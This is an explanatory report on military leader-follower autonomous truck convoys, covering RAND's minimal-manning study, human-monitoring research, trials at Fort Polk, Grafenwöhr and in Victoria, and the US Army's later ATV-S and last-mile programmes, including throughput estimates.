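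RAND expected the remaining soldiers to take on extra tasks, many of which involve watching and deciding, and warned that their mental load could rise. The convoy commander might have fewer vehicles to supervise, while the lead crews would have more because they would also manage the uncrewed trucks behind them. The Army would need more senior drivers and fewer beginners. Since senior drivers normally start as beginners, it might have to find another way to produce them. RAND advised the Army to prepare for the effects on recruitment, training and unit structure.

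McKay and colleagues foresaw pressure to introduce automated trucks before the Army had solved the trucks' problems, because leaders might want to put fewer soldiers at risk. RAND therefore wanted the Army to have accurate assessments of the technology's readiness and risks beforehand.

### Can one soldier watch a truck drive itself?

RAND considered human factors, the fit between the equipment and its user, the main technical weakness of minimal manning. It said design and training should address how to communicate what the sensors perceive, warn the soldier through more than one sense, and communicate with people outside the truck. Perry adds that the display for the monitoring soldier would have to give more information than the display in a follower truck that a soldier drives only occasionally.

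A good display may not be enough, because people are poor at watching for rare events. According to McWilliams and Ward, performance on such tasks falls mainly during the first 15 minutes and then levels off. Their review covers 20 articles on people who monitored partly automated cars. In one simulator experiment with 168 participants, a parked van suddenly pulled out in front of the car. Participants who were monitoring the automation reacted more slowly than those who were driving. In another study, 22 people drove on a real highway for an hour and pressed a button whenever they felt a vibration. They responded more slowly when the car was partly driving itself, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated session.

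Not every experiment found this effect. One with 30 participants and two emergencies per drive found no significant difference between automated and manual driving. In two others, participants watched for red cars or a particular billboard and did not become significantly slower. McWilliams and Ward suggest that a frequent secondary task may keep drivers alert. None of the drives lasted more than an hour, and the participants were not expecting an ambush, so the results may not apply to a soldier on a long and dangerous route.

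Even an alert person needs time to take over driving. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports an average reaction time of about 2.72 seconds after a takeover request. In its tests with real cars, two vehicles gave only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds of warning before leaving their lane. The Army's 2015 requirements allowed convoy speeds of up to 55 miles per hour. At that speed, a truck travels about 67 metres in 2.72 seconds, more than the shortest gap the Marine Corps recommends between vehicles.

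Taking the controls does not always prevent a crash either. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers braked but could do nothing more to avoid a collision. It also cites researchers who recommend that the car stop automatically in some situations, without trying to hand over control. This may be sensible on a civilian road, but in a convoy it would bring back the problem that the monitor is there to solve.

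These findings only partly weaken RAND's argument. If a truck detects an obstacle and stops safely, even a bored or drowsy soldier can look up and drive around it. A lapse of attention matters far more when the software misses a danger and the truck keeps moving, for example towards a ditch or a person. Minimal manning is therefore a fairly dependable way to get a halted truck moving again, but a much weaker safeguard against errors the truck does not detect. Henry warned that automation could cause complacency and thought training and discipline could counter it. The experiments suggest that discipline will not be enough, since attention also fades in people who are trying to do the job properly.

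The monitor would also have to do the assistant driver's job. Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives*, tested 40 six-person teams in a simulated three-vehicle convoy, with a driver and a lookout in each vehicle. Each team completed four 16-minute drives with different kinds of automated help. Afterwards, participants rated their workload on scales from 0 to 100. The drivers' average effort rating was 39 when the vehicles drove themselves, compared with 50 when they drove manually. The lookouts' rating stayed at about 60. Software that alerted the lead lookout to targets did not reduce the lookouts' workload either.

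In a minimally manned truck, automation would do much of the easier job and the remaining soldier would do the harder one. Having more to do might keep that soldier alert, or it might distract them from the truck's driving at the wrong moment. Stevenson and colleagues kept the two roles separate and measured how hard people felt they were working, so their results cannot show which is more likely. Only three of the 240 participants had served in the armed forces.

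### How the 2020 judgements have aged

RAND considered minimal manning ready for the Army to adapt for city streets and highways, and a demonstration suggested that developers could extend it to trails. The study's summary gave 2019 as the earliest possible date for empty followers to drive on highways, but the announcement of February 2020 put this several years away. RAND expected fully autonomous convoys to take much longer, and McKay said the technology for them did not yet exist.

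The companies building the Army's trucks were more confident. In 2020 Oshkosh and Robotic Research told the defence journalist Freedberg that they could remove all the people if the Army wanted, though both had a commercial interest in saying so. The Army kept a human driver in the lead truck, but its goal was to have no soldiers in the followers rather than one in each. The U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC* describes the aim as three soldiers in an armoured lead vehicle followed by nine uncrewed PLS trucks. Trials at Fort Polk in Louisiana covered at least 2,000 unmanned miles, according to Army Times, although soldiers rode along.

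By 2025 some analysts thought caution was the greater risk. Harvard's Belfer Center urged the Department of Defense to adopt commercially available self-driving software immediately and combine it with continuous experiments in frontline units. This proposal is close to RAND's idea of learning through use, but does not require a soldier to stay in every truck.

In its aims and trials, the Army has moved toward running followers empty sooner than RAND advised, but this does not make a halted convoy any safer. A remote driver might restart a stopped follower with nobody in the cab or on the road beside it, which would remove much of the need for a monitor. It would also make the convoy depend on a control link when an enemy has most reason to jam it.

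## Leader-follower trials at Fort Polk, Camp Grayling and abroad

At Fort Polk in Louisiana, one US Army transportation company worked for several years with 60 trucks that could follow a lead vehicle autonomously. Britain, Germany and Australia ran smaller trials of the same idea. These armies hope to run trucks with nobody in the cab eventually, but the follower trucks usually had someone on board in the trials where organisers reported this.

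### How a follower tracks its leader

The lead truck's computer records the path its driver takes and transmits it by radio to the trucks behind, which then drive the same path. Major Benjamin Hormann, the Army's project officer, compared this in Military Times to the video game Pac-Man, with the leader dropping electronic pellets and the followers gobbling them up. In each follower, an electronic kit works the accelerator, brakes and steering. The Army definition quoted by Army Times (2017) says the lead vehicle sends commands as well as data.

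The followers cannot rely on satellite positioning, which may fail in a canyon or near a jammer. Robotic Research, which developed the Army's driving software, therefore used landmarks, its president, Alberto Lacaze, told Breaking Defense in 2018. Cameras, radar and lasers on the lead truck detect fixed objects such as trees, telephone poles, rocks and potholes, and the truck transmits their positions. When a follower reaches one of these objects, it measures its own distance from it. If the leader passed 1.9 metres to the left of a pole and the follower measures 1.8 metres, the follower has drifted ten centimetres to the right and steers back. Between landmarks it uses inertial navigation, which calculates position from gyroscopes and accelerometers.

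Something may have moved onto the road since the leader passed, so each follower's sensors also have to detect people, animals, vehicles and rubble. The software must distinguish a rock from tall grass, a low branch or a cloud of dust, or the truck will keep stopping unnecessarily. This was still very hard in 2018.

A follower can keep either a fixed distance or a fixed delay behind the truck in front. With a fixed delay, the distance depends on speed:

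gap = speed × delay

At 40 km/h a truck covers about 11 metres a second, so a 4-second delay gives a gap of about 44 metres. Nine followers then stretch over some 400 metres. At 80 km/h both distances double. To keep the 100-metre gaps that Killblane considers ideal, a convoy at 40 km/h would need a 9-second delay and would stretch over 900 metres.

The software must enforce a minimum distance as well as a fixed delay. By the formula, the gap falls to zero when the leader stops, so a follower that only repeated the leader's path would run into it about four seconds later.

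The lead driver has to allow for the length of the whole column. With nine followers at four seconds each, the last truck reaches a junction 36 seconds after the first, whatever the speed. *Modeling and Development of Operation Guidelines for Leader-Follower Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator Vehicles* (Hu and Tang, 2020) examines this problem for a pair of road-maintenance trucks in Missouri. The second truck carries a crash cushion to protect the first from traffic behind. If the leader crosses a junction at the end of a green light, the follower may have to wait, and cars can then cut in between the two and make the system fail. When turning or changing lanes, the driver needs a gap in the traffic long enough for both trucks. A military driver with nine followers would need a much longer gap, or somebody to stop the traffic.

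A follower in Lacaze's system needs only the recorded landmarks, so it can drive the route hours or days after the leader, and Lacaze said a truck could even follow a leader "from last month". This would allow a convoy with nobody in it. However, an hour's delay at 40 km/h puts the leader 40 kilometres ahead, so the followers' record of the road could be as out of date as a pre-set route.

### When satellite positioning, the radio or a truck fails

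Losing satellite positioning should do the least harm. Perry expected a truck that steers by satellite to stop when it loses the signal, but Robotic Research's followers could continue on landmarks and inertial navigation. Lacaze put the average inertial error at ten centimetres after 100 metres and said one landmark a mile would be enough in most areas. If the error grew in proportion to distance, it would reach about 1.6 metres after a mile. On open ground this may not matter, and towns and forests have plenty of landmarks. The worst case would be a cleared lane through a desert minefield, where there are few landmarks and an error of that size could take a truck out of the lane.

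Losing the radio is more serious because the follower stops receiving new path data. In the 40 km/h example, the first follower would have about 44 metres of recorded path left, and the ninth would have about 400 metres if it had been receiving the path directly from the lead truck. When its path ran out, each truck would have to stop, navigate by some other means or track the vehicle ahead with its own sensors.

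A poor connection can also make followers stray from the leader's path. *ConvoyNext* (2025) reports an experiment with three one-sixth-scale electric buggies that drove around an eight-metre-long oval and exchanged messages ten times a second. When all the messages arrived, the buggies followed nearly identical paths. When the experimenters dropped half of them, the followers overshot the corners. The result shows the kind of error to expect with trucks, but the buggies and the oval were too small to show how large it would be.

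Some researchers are trying to do without radio between the vehicles, which would also make a convoy harder to detect. Antonyshyn, Marques de Araujo and Givigi (2026), in *Constant Time-Delay Leader Following with Neural Networks and Invariant Extended Kalman Filters*, trained a neural network to reconstruct the leader's path from the follower's observations of the leader and a record of the follower's own movements. They tested it indoors on two wheeled robots, with a person driving the leader and the follower repeating its path ten seconds later.

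The average error over nine runs was about 0.88 metres, on a measure that also counts heading errors. The leader drove at no more than 0.3 metres a second in the ordinary runs, so a ten-second delay put the robots at most about three metres apart, and an error of almost a metre is large at that distance. The follower also had an easier task than a truck, which would have to find its leader through dust, darkness or rain, because a motion-capture system in the room supplied the leader's position, with some artificial noise added.

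If a truck in the middle of the column breaks down, the effect on the trucks behind it depends on where they get their data. In the Army's 2015 concept, a follower stopped when a bomb disabled the truck in front and cut off its signal. Robotic Research's followers did not need the vehicle ahead in view, and the *ConvoyNext* buggies received data from every vehicle in front of them, so with either design data could still reach the rear trucks. But the recorded path would still lead through the disabled truck. At Fort Polk, a soldier could take over, drive around it and rejoin the route.

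Losing the leader is easier to plan for, because every truck in the Army's convoys had the full kit and any of them could take over. But the replacement would need a driver to lead in the usual way.

### Expedient Leader-Follower at Fort Polk

The Army called its project Expedient Leader-Follower. According to Bobzin and colleagues, the project's supporters proposed a seven-year plan in 2017, but the Army's Chief of Staff rejected it and asked for something "good enough" within 36 months. The Army approved the requirement in May 2017. The following year it gave Robotic Research a three-year, $49.7 million contract for the kits (Tadjdeh, 2022, *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*). Oshkosh, which builds the PLS, supplied the equipment that lets a computer work the truck's controls.

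The 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, one of two active-duty PLS companies in the Army, received 60 of the trucks. It had two platoons of 30 trucks, each divided into squads of ten. Its soldiers had begun training on the kits by early 2020, and that September the Army started a year-long demonstration with a kit on every truck. The company kept to its normal training cycle while a separate team studied how the Army's manuals and courses would need to change.

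Accounts differ on how many trucks followed each leader. Military Times reports that nine was typical. Axios' *The Army steps up its pace on self-driving cars* (2019) put the expected number at about six. Jim Frelk, an executive at Robotic Research, told Tadjdeh that a convoy usually had seven or eight vehicles in all. The U.S. Army article of 2021 is probably the most reliable, because the company's commander co-wrote it. It says the company trained with four followers per leader and that nine was the goal for the 2030s.

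Going from four uncrewed followers per leader to nine would free far fewer soldiers than going from none to four. With two soldiers in every truck, the company would need 120 soldiers to move all 60 trucks at once. With four followers per leader, it would need 24 soldiers in 12 lead trucks, freeing 96. With nine, it would need 12 soldiers in six lead trucks, freeing another 12.

The Army said it did not intend to shrink its truck companies. It wanted the soldiers freed from driving to crew armoured escort vehicles, rest, or do other work in the assembly area. Hormann pointed out that a long convoy run can last 17 hours. If crews took turns, the trucks could run around the clock, which would deliver more supplies but also put the lead crews and escorts on the road more often.

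Software drove the trucks for the 2,000 or more "unmanned" miles at Fort Polk, but soldiers rode along to deal with problems and to protect them, as the trucks had no weapons. Before the trials, Breaking Defense had written that keeping soldiers aboard could also help because they could watch for ambushes and fire back while the truck drove itself.

The 2,000 miles driven is not much, even for a test with people aboard. If the figure is the total for all the trucks, each drove about 33 miles on average. In autumn 2021, trucks and other vehicles drove another 3,000 miles at Project Convergence, an annual Army experiment held that year in Arizona. The Army's 2015 concept required the system to average 15,000 miles between failures that shut it down. If such failures occur at random, the Army would need to drive about 45,000 miles without one to be 95 percent confident that the system meets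 that standard.

Every month the company went on a three-to-five-day training mission and reported back to the engineers. When soldiers asked for grid lines on the camera images used for remote driving, the engineers added them within 90 days. The company also trained its own instructors to keep up its skills. Robotic Research continued to provide technical support, so the trials do not show how well an ordinary unit could maintain the kits alone.

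The engineers aimed to update the software every 90 days and tested new versions at Camp Grayling in Michigan before soldiers received them. *New Autonomous Technologies at Camp Grayling Greatly Reduce Risks* (Thomas, 2021) quotes an engineer working on robotic combat vehicles there as saying that soldiers should not have to deal with software bugs. Major upgrades also needed safety testing. *Leader–Follower vehicles to offer Army increased operational capability* (Wakefield, 2021) reports that one was undergoing this testing at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland in April 2021.

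Some updates automated small jobs that a crew would otherwise do. On command, the trucks could form a column or park in a line. Another update let the whole convoy reverse with trailers while everyone stayed inside. Previously, a soldier had to get out and insert a locking pin before a truck with a trailer could reverse, so an uncrewed truck would have had to wait for someone to walk over to it.

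The followers only did what the leader did, so they would not stop at a stop sign or turn left on their own. Hormann said this ruled out trips on civilian roads. Both Hormann and Frelk said that parts of the system still needed toughening, and Frelk wanted the kit to work better with the rest of the truck. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the U.S. Army article's claim that the trucks had shown they could drive on any surface and in any conditions as if each had a full crew. None of these accounts gives the number of times soldiers had to take over, which would be the most useful evidence.

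In 2021 the Army planned to have six PLS companies with the kits, including four that it would activate in fiscal year 2023, but in 2023 it closed the project and paid the contractors to turn the fleet back into ordinary trucks. The Army told Breaking Defense that it would stop developing its own system and look for commercial driving kits through a new competition. The article mentions no complaint about the trucks' performance, and Robotic Research hoped to take part in the competition. The closure is therefore not good evidence that the technology failed, although no version of the kit had reached production after six years of work.

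### The last tactical mile at Camp Grayling

Truck convoys do not bring supplies all the way to the troops. On their shorter runs, PLS trucks deliver to points one to twelve kilometres behind the fighting units. Smaller vehicles or people then carry the supplies over what soldiers call the **last tactical mile**, the stretch beyond the last point that ordinary trucks can reach.

In August 2019, US and British engineers and soldiers tried to cover both stages in one demonstration, Coalition Assured Autonomous Resupply, at Camp Grayling. The convoy had two US Humvees, two US light trucks and two British HX-60 trucks, all with the same American driving kit (U.S. Army, 2019). In one mode, New Atlas reports, the other vehicles followed the lead vehicle through a series of waypoints, using its data and their own sensors.

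At the end of the truck route, the supplies had to be divided into smaller loads. An uncrewed forklift moved cargo around the site. Viking, a British ground robot, brought supplies to an American one, the Multi-Utility Tactical Transport, and drones flew ammunition, food and medical supplies towards the front. The American robot followed waypoints, but a person in a Humvee could also drive it remotely. It carried a non-lethal version of a remotely operated weapon station for defence.

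These vehicles added work besides driving. Each transfer needs a person or machine to unload one vehicle and load the next, and the US robot also needed a controller in a second vehicle. An army that counts only the drivers it removes could miss the people it adds at the transfer points. The forklift was one attempt to avoid adding workers there, but the accounts omit how many people supervised it and who packed the smaller loads.

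The main technical achievement was getting vehicles from two countries and several companies to work together. Peter Stockel of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory said the partners had learned a great deal about the technology's reliability from three years of joint work. The two accounts give no figures for distance driven, stoppages or interventions, so they do not show how reliable the technology was.

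A senior British Army officer said in 2019 that putting the results to use was a priority. Progress since then has been slow. Rheinmetall (2026), the German company that builds the HX trucks, announced in July 2026 that British soldiers had operated the first autonomous HX convoy in the United Kingdom. The soldiers, from 27 Regiment Royal Logistic Corps, trained for two weeks at Aldershot using Rheinmetall's own driving kit. They learned the roles of convoy commander, lead driver and safety driver. They practised handling blocked routes and disabled vehicles, on and off the road, to prepare for a Project Convergence exercise in California.

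### Highways in Australia and certification in Germany

The Australian Army took its convoy onto a public highway, which Hormann had ruled out for the Fort Polk trucks. It worked with Deakin University, which developed the system for modified army cargo trucks. The Australian Department of Defence's *Autonomous truck project passes major milestone* (2021) describes two weeks of trials with a five-vehicle convoy at a military proving ground in Victoria. The project cost A$3.5 million, far less than the American one. The minister responsible warned that both regulations and technology stood in the way of regular use.

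On 6 June 2023, four autonomous trucks followed a crewed leader along two Victorian highways from Mangalore Airfield to the Puckapunyal army base. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) calls this the Army's first such convoy on a public road in Australia. But *Autonomous Army convoy hits the highway* (2023), by NTRO, the transport research organisation that helped run the trial, mentions an earlier drive on public roads around the Bathurst motor-racing circuit in October 2022. It describes the 2023 drive more precisely as the first on an open highway.

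The convoy needed a permit from Victoria's transport department, and NTRO prepared extra tests and a safety plan to get approval. The trucks had to follow the leader's path while keeping their distance from other traffic and stopping safely. A highway has its own dangers, but it has lane markings and a good surface, unlike the rough ground that worried RAND. Neither the department nor NTRO says whether anyone rode in the following trucks.

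German accounts are clearer about who was aboard. For the InterRoC (Interoperable Robotic Convoy) project, Rheinmetall fitted two HX2 trucks with the same driving kit that the US Army used in its Oshkosh trucks. In autumn 2022, German and American vehicles formed a convoy of five at the Grafenwöhr training area in Bavaria. A person drove the lead vehicle, and each follower had a backup driver who could take over if something went wrong. These details come from the company's own account, *InterRoC research project* (2022), published in EDR Magazine.

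Over two weeks the convoy drove 1,051 kilometres autonomously and climbed a 40 percent slope. It was 1,100 metres long at its longest, which would put the gaps between its five vehicles at over 250 metres if they were evenly spaced. This spacing may test the radios well, but it is far wider than the Marine Corps advises for a convoy that may have to defend itself.

The vehicles could also operate for more than 75 minutes without anyone intervening. If 75 minutes was close to the limit, a 17-hour convoy run like the one Hormann described would need about 13 interventions. The number could be much lower, because a driver may have ended the longest run for reasons unrelated to the software.

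*Cooperative & Highly Automated Convoy Driving*, a later German study by Fraunhofer FKIE, looked more closely at the people in the cab. At Bad Fallingbostel, two InterRoC trucks repeatedly drove a course of about five kilometres, both with soldiers driving and with the automation switched on, while cameras recorded the trucks and the people inside. In interviews afterwards, participants indicated that technical problems had made their tasks harder. They also suggested changes to the control unit, which both the convoy's operator and the safety drivers depend on. The researchers redesigned its interface and tested it with soldiers in a simulator on a moving platform.

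One of the researchers' standard tests was a handover, in which the automation asks the safety driver to take control. The experiments with car drivers showed that handovers can be difficult. The researchers concluded that it was still unclear how well people can control such trucks and how authorities should certify them.

Certification has since become a goal of the project. According to European Security & Defence (2026), the German armed forces commissioned a second industrial team in June 2026, led by the drone maker Quantum Systems, to develop and test convoy trucks and study a standard process for certifying them. One crewed truck will guide several uncrewed followers by automation or teleoperation, according to Großwald's *Quantum Systems and Daimler Truck Join the Bundeswehr's InterRoC Convoy Project*. The companies want approval for road traffic by 2027. The contract covers research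 and does not include an order for trucks.

### Who stayed aboard, and why

| Trial | Convoy | People in the follower trucks | Their purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp Grayling, 2019 | Six US and British vehicles | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fort Polk, from 2020 | Usually one leader and four followers | Soldiers | Take over when needed, solve problems and guard the convoy |
| Grafenwöhr, 2022 | Five German and US vehicles | Backup drivers | Step in after a malfunction |
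| Victoria, 2023 | One leader and four followers | Not reported | Not reported |
| Aldershot, 2026 | Size not reported | Soldiers trained as safety drivers | Not reported; presumably to step in after a malfunction |

At Fort Polk and Grafenwöhr, the people in the follower vehicles did much the same job as the monitors in RAND's minimally manned convoy, but for different reasons. RAND wanted a soldier in each truck so that an enemy could not catch the convoy at a halt. The German backup drivers were there mainly because the software might make a mistake. An army could remove a backup driver once it trusted the software, but RAND's argument would still apply, because even a reliable truck can stop in front of an obstacle.

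Having people aboard made the trials safer but less informative about empty trucks. When a follower stopped, a soldier could take the wheel, so the trials did not show how long an empty truck would block the road or who would walk back to it. Soldiers at Fort Polk also provided the convoy's security. The trials showed that software could do much of the driving on the routes tested, but they provided much less evidence about towing, repairs and defence with nobody in the cab.

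The lead driver stayed partly because the Army had not yet accepted a convoy with nobody in the lead vehicle, as a manager at Oshkosh said in 2018. Lacaze also argued for keeping people in the convoy because they are better at noticing signs of a bomb or an ambush, such as loose rubbish, trodden grass or freshly dug earth. They can also tell whether an overhanging branch will brush the cab or break the windscreen. A follower that copies its leader benefits from the driver's judgement.

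By 2021 Army engineers were working on a lead truck that could run with nobody aboard. Halleaux (2021), in *U.S. Army, Lockheed Martin demonstrate 5G Capability*, describes a test that combined the leader-follower trucks with a mobile 5G network carried by a drone. Driving the lead truck remotely over such a network would keep the driver out of danger, but the whole column could stop if the enemy shot down the drone.

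## US Army programmes since 2023: self-driving kits and vehicles without cabs

After the US Army gave up its own self-driving system in 2023, it turned to technology that companies had already developed. Its heavy Palletized Load System (PLS) trucks will get a commercial self-driving kit and keep their cabs. For shorter trips nearer the front, the Army is trying out smaller vehicles, some of which have no place for a driver.

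### The Autonomous Transport Vehicle System

The kit for the PLS is called the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S). It combines sensors, computers, radios and driving software, and it works on trucks whose steering, brakes and accelerator already respond to electronic signals. In December 2023 the Army awarded three companies contracts worth a total of $14.8 million to build four prototypes each (Higgins, 2023, *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*). The companies were Carnegie Robotics, Neya Systems and Robotic Research, now called Forterra, which had made the kits for Fort Polk. That is about $1.2 million per prototype, but the contracts also paid for development, so a production kit could cost much less.

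The 2023 plan had three phases. Each company would first demonstrate its four trucks. Up to two companies would then add two trucks each for formal Army tests. The winner would build another 35, making 41 in all, for the first unit. An older Army manual, *Motor Transport Operations*, lists 48 trucks for a PLS company, and the company at Fort Polk had 60, so 41 would equip most of a company.

Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Begin Fielding First Autonomous Logistics Trucks In FY '27* reports that the Army chose Carnegie and Forterra as finalists in autumn 2024 but did not announce the choice at the time. Officials made it public at a conference in February 2025, which Breaking Defense covered in *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*. They planned to use the trucks in that year's Project Convergence exercise and then give prototypes to soldiers of the 3rd Infantry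 Division in Georgia.

In 2026 the Army chose Carnegie over the company whose software its soldiers knew best from Fort Polk. On 3 June it asked only Carnegie to submit a proposal for a ten-year production contract, according to a copy of the notice in SamSearch's *AUTONOMOUS TRANSPORT VEHICLE SYSTEM (ATV-S)* (2026).

In early 2025 the Army aimed to equip the first unit in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. By February 2026 the target had slipped to early fiscal 2028 (Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer*). After choosing Carnegie, the Army brought the target forward to the middle of fiscal 2027 (Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*). If that holds, a unit should receive its prototypes around March or April 2027, about ten years after the Army approved the requirement for the Fort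 Polk trucks.

### Three automated modes and a steering wheel

The June notice lists three modes: convoy operations (autonomous movement within a formation), teleoperation and waypoint navigation. The programme's 2023 slides, in NDIA's *PM Force Projection*, add a manual mode for soldiers who want to drive. The slides also describe groups of up to four followers, as at Fort Polk, with gaps the crew can adjust.

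One delivery could use every mode. Suppose five trucks have to take ammunition from a depot to troops 80 kilometres away:

- On public roads near the depot, soldiers may have to drive all five trucks manually, because the local authorities have not approved the software.
- On the military supply route, a crew drives the first truck and the other four follow in convoy mode.
- If a fallen tree stops one follower, a soldier at a control station steers it around the tree by teleoperation. If the control link is down, somebody walks over, climbs in and drives.
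- For the last few kilometres, which enemy artillery can reach, the lead crew gets out and sends the trucks on by waypoint navigation, along a track that a patrol has checked that morning.
- At the unloading point, a soldier takes over by teleoperation to place each truck exactly where the receiving troops want it.

This sequence is only an illustration, but it shows how conditions affect the choice of mode. Convoy mode suits a road that a lead crew should check before the other trucks use it. Waypoint navigation suits a route that is too dangerous for a lead crew but that someone has checked recently. Teleoperation is for short, awkward movements, and jamming would rule it out first because the operator needs continuous video. Somebody also has to notice when the current mode no longer works. In a convoy this would often be the lead crew, who are busy driving, and RAND had already warned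 that their mental load could rise.

In 2024 a US unit tried switching between manual and automated driving on a long convoy across the highways of Saudi Arabia. The driver of its autonomous transport vehicle could operate it "manually or in a robotic state", a sergeant said in DVIDS's *Autonomous Vehicles Showcase U.S. Army Innovation at Native Fury 2024*. The drive was meant to show senior officers that the system could cope with long hours and harsh conditions.

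The newest PLS, the A2, has some automated safety features even in manual mode. Shephard's *US Army to receive Oshkosh's next-gen autonomy-ready trucks by December* lists lane-departure warnings, stability control and automatic braking before a collision. These features can prevent accidents even if the Army never fits the self-driving kit.

### Can a truck company deliver 50 percent more?

Major General Michelle Donahue, head of the Army's Combined Arms Support Command, said in February 2025 that the Army expected its divisional composite truck companies to raise their "sustained throughput by 50 percent". Throughput is the tonnage a company delivers over a given time. Donahue did not mention a trial that had achieved this increase. The idea, according to the programme's slides for NDIA (2024), is that a convoy that needs fewer drivers no longer has to stop when its drivers need rest.

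The effect is easy to calculate:

tons per day = trucks × tons per truck × hours in use ÷ hours per trip

Trucks can be used for more hours if they don't have to stop for drivers to rest. For example, ten PLS trucks with trailers deliver 330 tons per trip, since each truck and each trailer carries 16.5 tons. If a round trip takes eight hours, with three hours' driving each way and an hour each for loading and unloading, then loading and unloading take a quarter of the time. The share is similar in a sample convoy report in the U.S. Army's *FM 55-15*, an older planning manual, where they take 2 hours 33 minutes of a trip of 10 hours 33 minutes.

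With two soldiers in every cab, the trucks might start loading at 06:00 and return at 14:00, then go out again and return at 22:00, having delivered 660 tons. The drivers would then sleep until 06:00.

With the kits, the ten trucks form two groups, each with a crewed leader and four uncrewed followers. Only two trucks need drivers, so the crews can take turns. Two fresh crews set out at 22:00 and complete a third trip by 06:00, bringing the total delivered to 990 tons, 50 percent more than without the kits.

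These hours were chosen to match the Army's number, and the result depends on how long crews rest. U.S. Army Europe's *Prevention of Motor-Vehicle Accidents* (2020) gives four hours of uninterrupted sleep a day as the minimum for satisfactory performance under tactical conditions. Crews sleeping four hours could average 2.5 trips a day, so a third trip would add only 20 percent. But Donahue was talking about sustained throughput, and few commanders would want to run a truck company on four hours' sleep for long. Crews limited to a 12-hour working day would average 1.5 trips, and round-the-clock driving would double the tonnage.

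The trucks cannot really run for 24 hours a day, however, because they still need fuel and repairs. While the drivers slept, other soldiers could do this work without reducing the tonnage delivered. With no rest period, the work reduces driving time. The table adds some plausible delays to the example.

| Arrangement | Hours in use | Hours per trip | Trips per day | Tons per day | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
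| Crews sleep for eight hours | 16 | 8 | 2 | 660 | – |
| No stop for driver rest | 24 | 8 | 3 | 990 | 50% |
| Three hours a day for fuel and maintenance | 21 | 8 | 2.6 | 866 | 31% |
| The same, plus an hour's extra wait on each trip | 21 | 9 | 2.3 | 770 | 17% |
| Escorts for only two trips | 16 | 8 | 2 | 660 | 0% |

Loading time does not reduce the percentage if it is the same by day and by night, because it slows crewed and uncrewed trucks equally. But if the depot cannot keep up, more trips may only lengthen the queue. A truck unit relies on the units it serves to have the cargo, people and lifting equipment ready, and those people also need sleep. The problem is worst on what the Army calls local hauls, where loading and unloading take longer than driving.

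The PLS should do better than most trucks here because it lifts its own cargo platforms. New Atlas reports that an operator can load or unload the truck and trailer in under five minutes without leaving the cab. An uncrewed follower has no operator in the cab, so someone at the depot has to do it, or the lead crew has to go from truck to truck.

Escort crews also need rest, so a third trip would need a second escort team for the same vehicles. The team Henry describes has twelve soldiers. In the example, the ten trucks used to have twenty drivers. Two crews for each lead truck take eight of them, and the other twelve could form the second escort team. The company could therefore make the third trip with the people it already has, but it would have nobody to spare.

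The Army expects the kits both to expose fewer soldiers to attack and to deliver more supplies, but these two benefits partly compete. In the example, a crewed convoy puts 32 soldiers on the road twice a day, or 64 soldier-trips. With the kits, 16 soldiers go out three times a day, or 48 soldier-trips. Each trip takes half as many soldiers, but daily exposure falls by only a quarter because the company uses the time it gains to make a third trip. Exposure per ton delivered falls by half.

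An army with enough drivers can also keep its trucks moving without automation. In a relay, fresh drivers or tractors take over for each stretch of the route. *Motor Transport Operations* calls this the most efficient way to haul cargo over long distances. The self-driving kits would let a company keep its trucks moving in much the same way without more drivers. They would add little to the tonnage hauled by a unit that already has a relief crew for every truck.

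Henry suggested in 2018 that soldiers could instead rest in the trucks while the software drove. This would work only if nobody aboard had to monitor the road. Under RAND's minimal manning, the soldier in each follower truck would be on duty for the whole trip, so the trucks would still have to stop for rest or change crews.

Another difficulty is that Donahue's figure was for whole companies. The U.S. Army's *Streamlining composite truck companies* describes a heavy composite company in which two of the four truck platoons drive the PLS and the others drive tank transporters and medium trucks. If the PLS platoons moved half the company's tonnage and only they had the kit, their output would have to double to raise the company's total by 50 percent. In the example, this would take four eight-hour trips in one day. The Army may have been counting on adapting the kit to other trucks, which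 it named as a possibility in 2023, and the divisional companies may have a different mix of vehicles.

For the PLS trucks alone, 50 percent is possible. Allowing three hours a day for fuel and maintenance, this works only if the trucks currently stand still for at least ten hours out of 24, and if depots and escorts work through the night. For a whole company, 50 percent looks too high until the kit works on more than one type of truck.

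### Smaller vehicles for the stretch beyond the trucks

PLS trucks unload some kilometres behind the fighting units. The Army's newer projects are for vehicles that take the supplies from there.

| | Project Sustainment | Infantry Last Tactical Mile | Pacific tests in Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry supplies to and from a company | Supply infantry at the front and bring back casualties | Supply dispersed troops and bring back casualties |
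| Companies | Five | Six | Six |
| Vehicles | Medium-sized, some without cabs | Light off-road vehicles and robots | Various sizes |
| Next step | Trials with units, early 2027 | Operational assessment, early 2027 | Up to six prototype awards, then an operational assessment |

In May 2025, the Army cancelled its Robotic Combat Vehicle, a tracked vehicle designed to carry different equipment, partly because of its cost. It then looked for a cheaper wheeled vehicle, according to Cazalet (2026) in *AUSA 2026*. In mid-2026, it chose AM General, American Rheinmetall, Carnegie Robotics, HDT Robotics and Stratom for Project Sustainment. According to Molinelli (2026) in *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT*, the contracts last 18 months and the vehicles are to deliver supplies close to the line of fire, but not all the way to it. The project has also absorbed an earlier plan for a medium-sized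 load carrier.

Not all five companies offer a complete vehicle. The Army selected Carnegie for its navigation sensors and Stratom for automated cargo handling, which could reduce the number of people needed to transfer loads from truck to robot. Molinelli found it unclear what some of the companies would end up doing.

American Rheinmetall is to deliver four hybrid supply vehicles to the Army under a two-year contract, according to Today's Trucking's *American Rheinmetall taps Harbinger platform for Army autonomous logistics vehicles*. The truck maker Harbinger supplies the chassis, and Forterra, which lost the competition for the PLS kit, supplies the driving software. Primordial Labs provides an interface that lets soldiers give the vehicles spoken orders.

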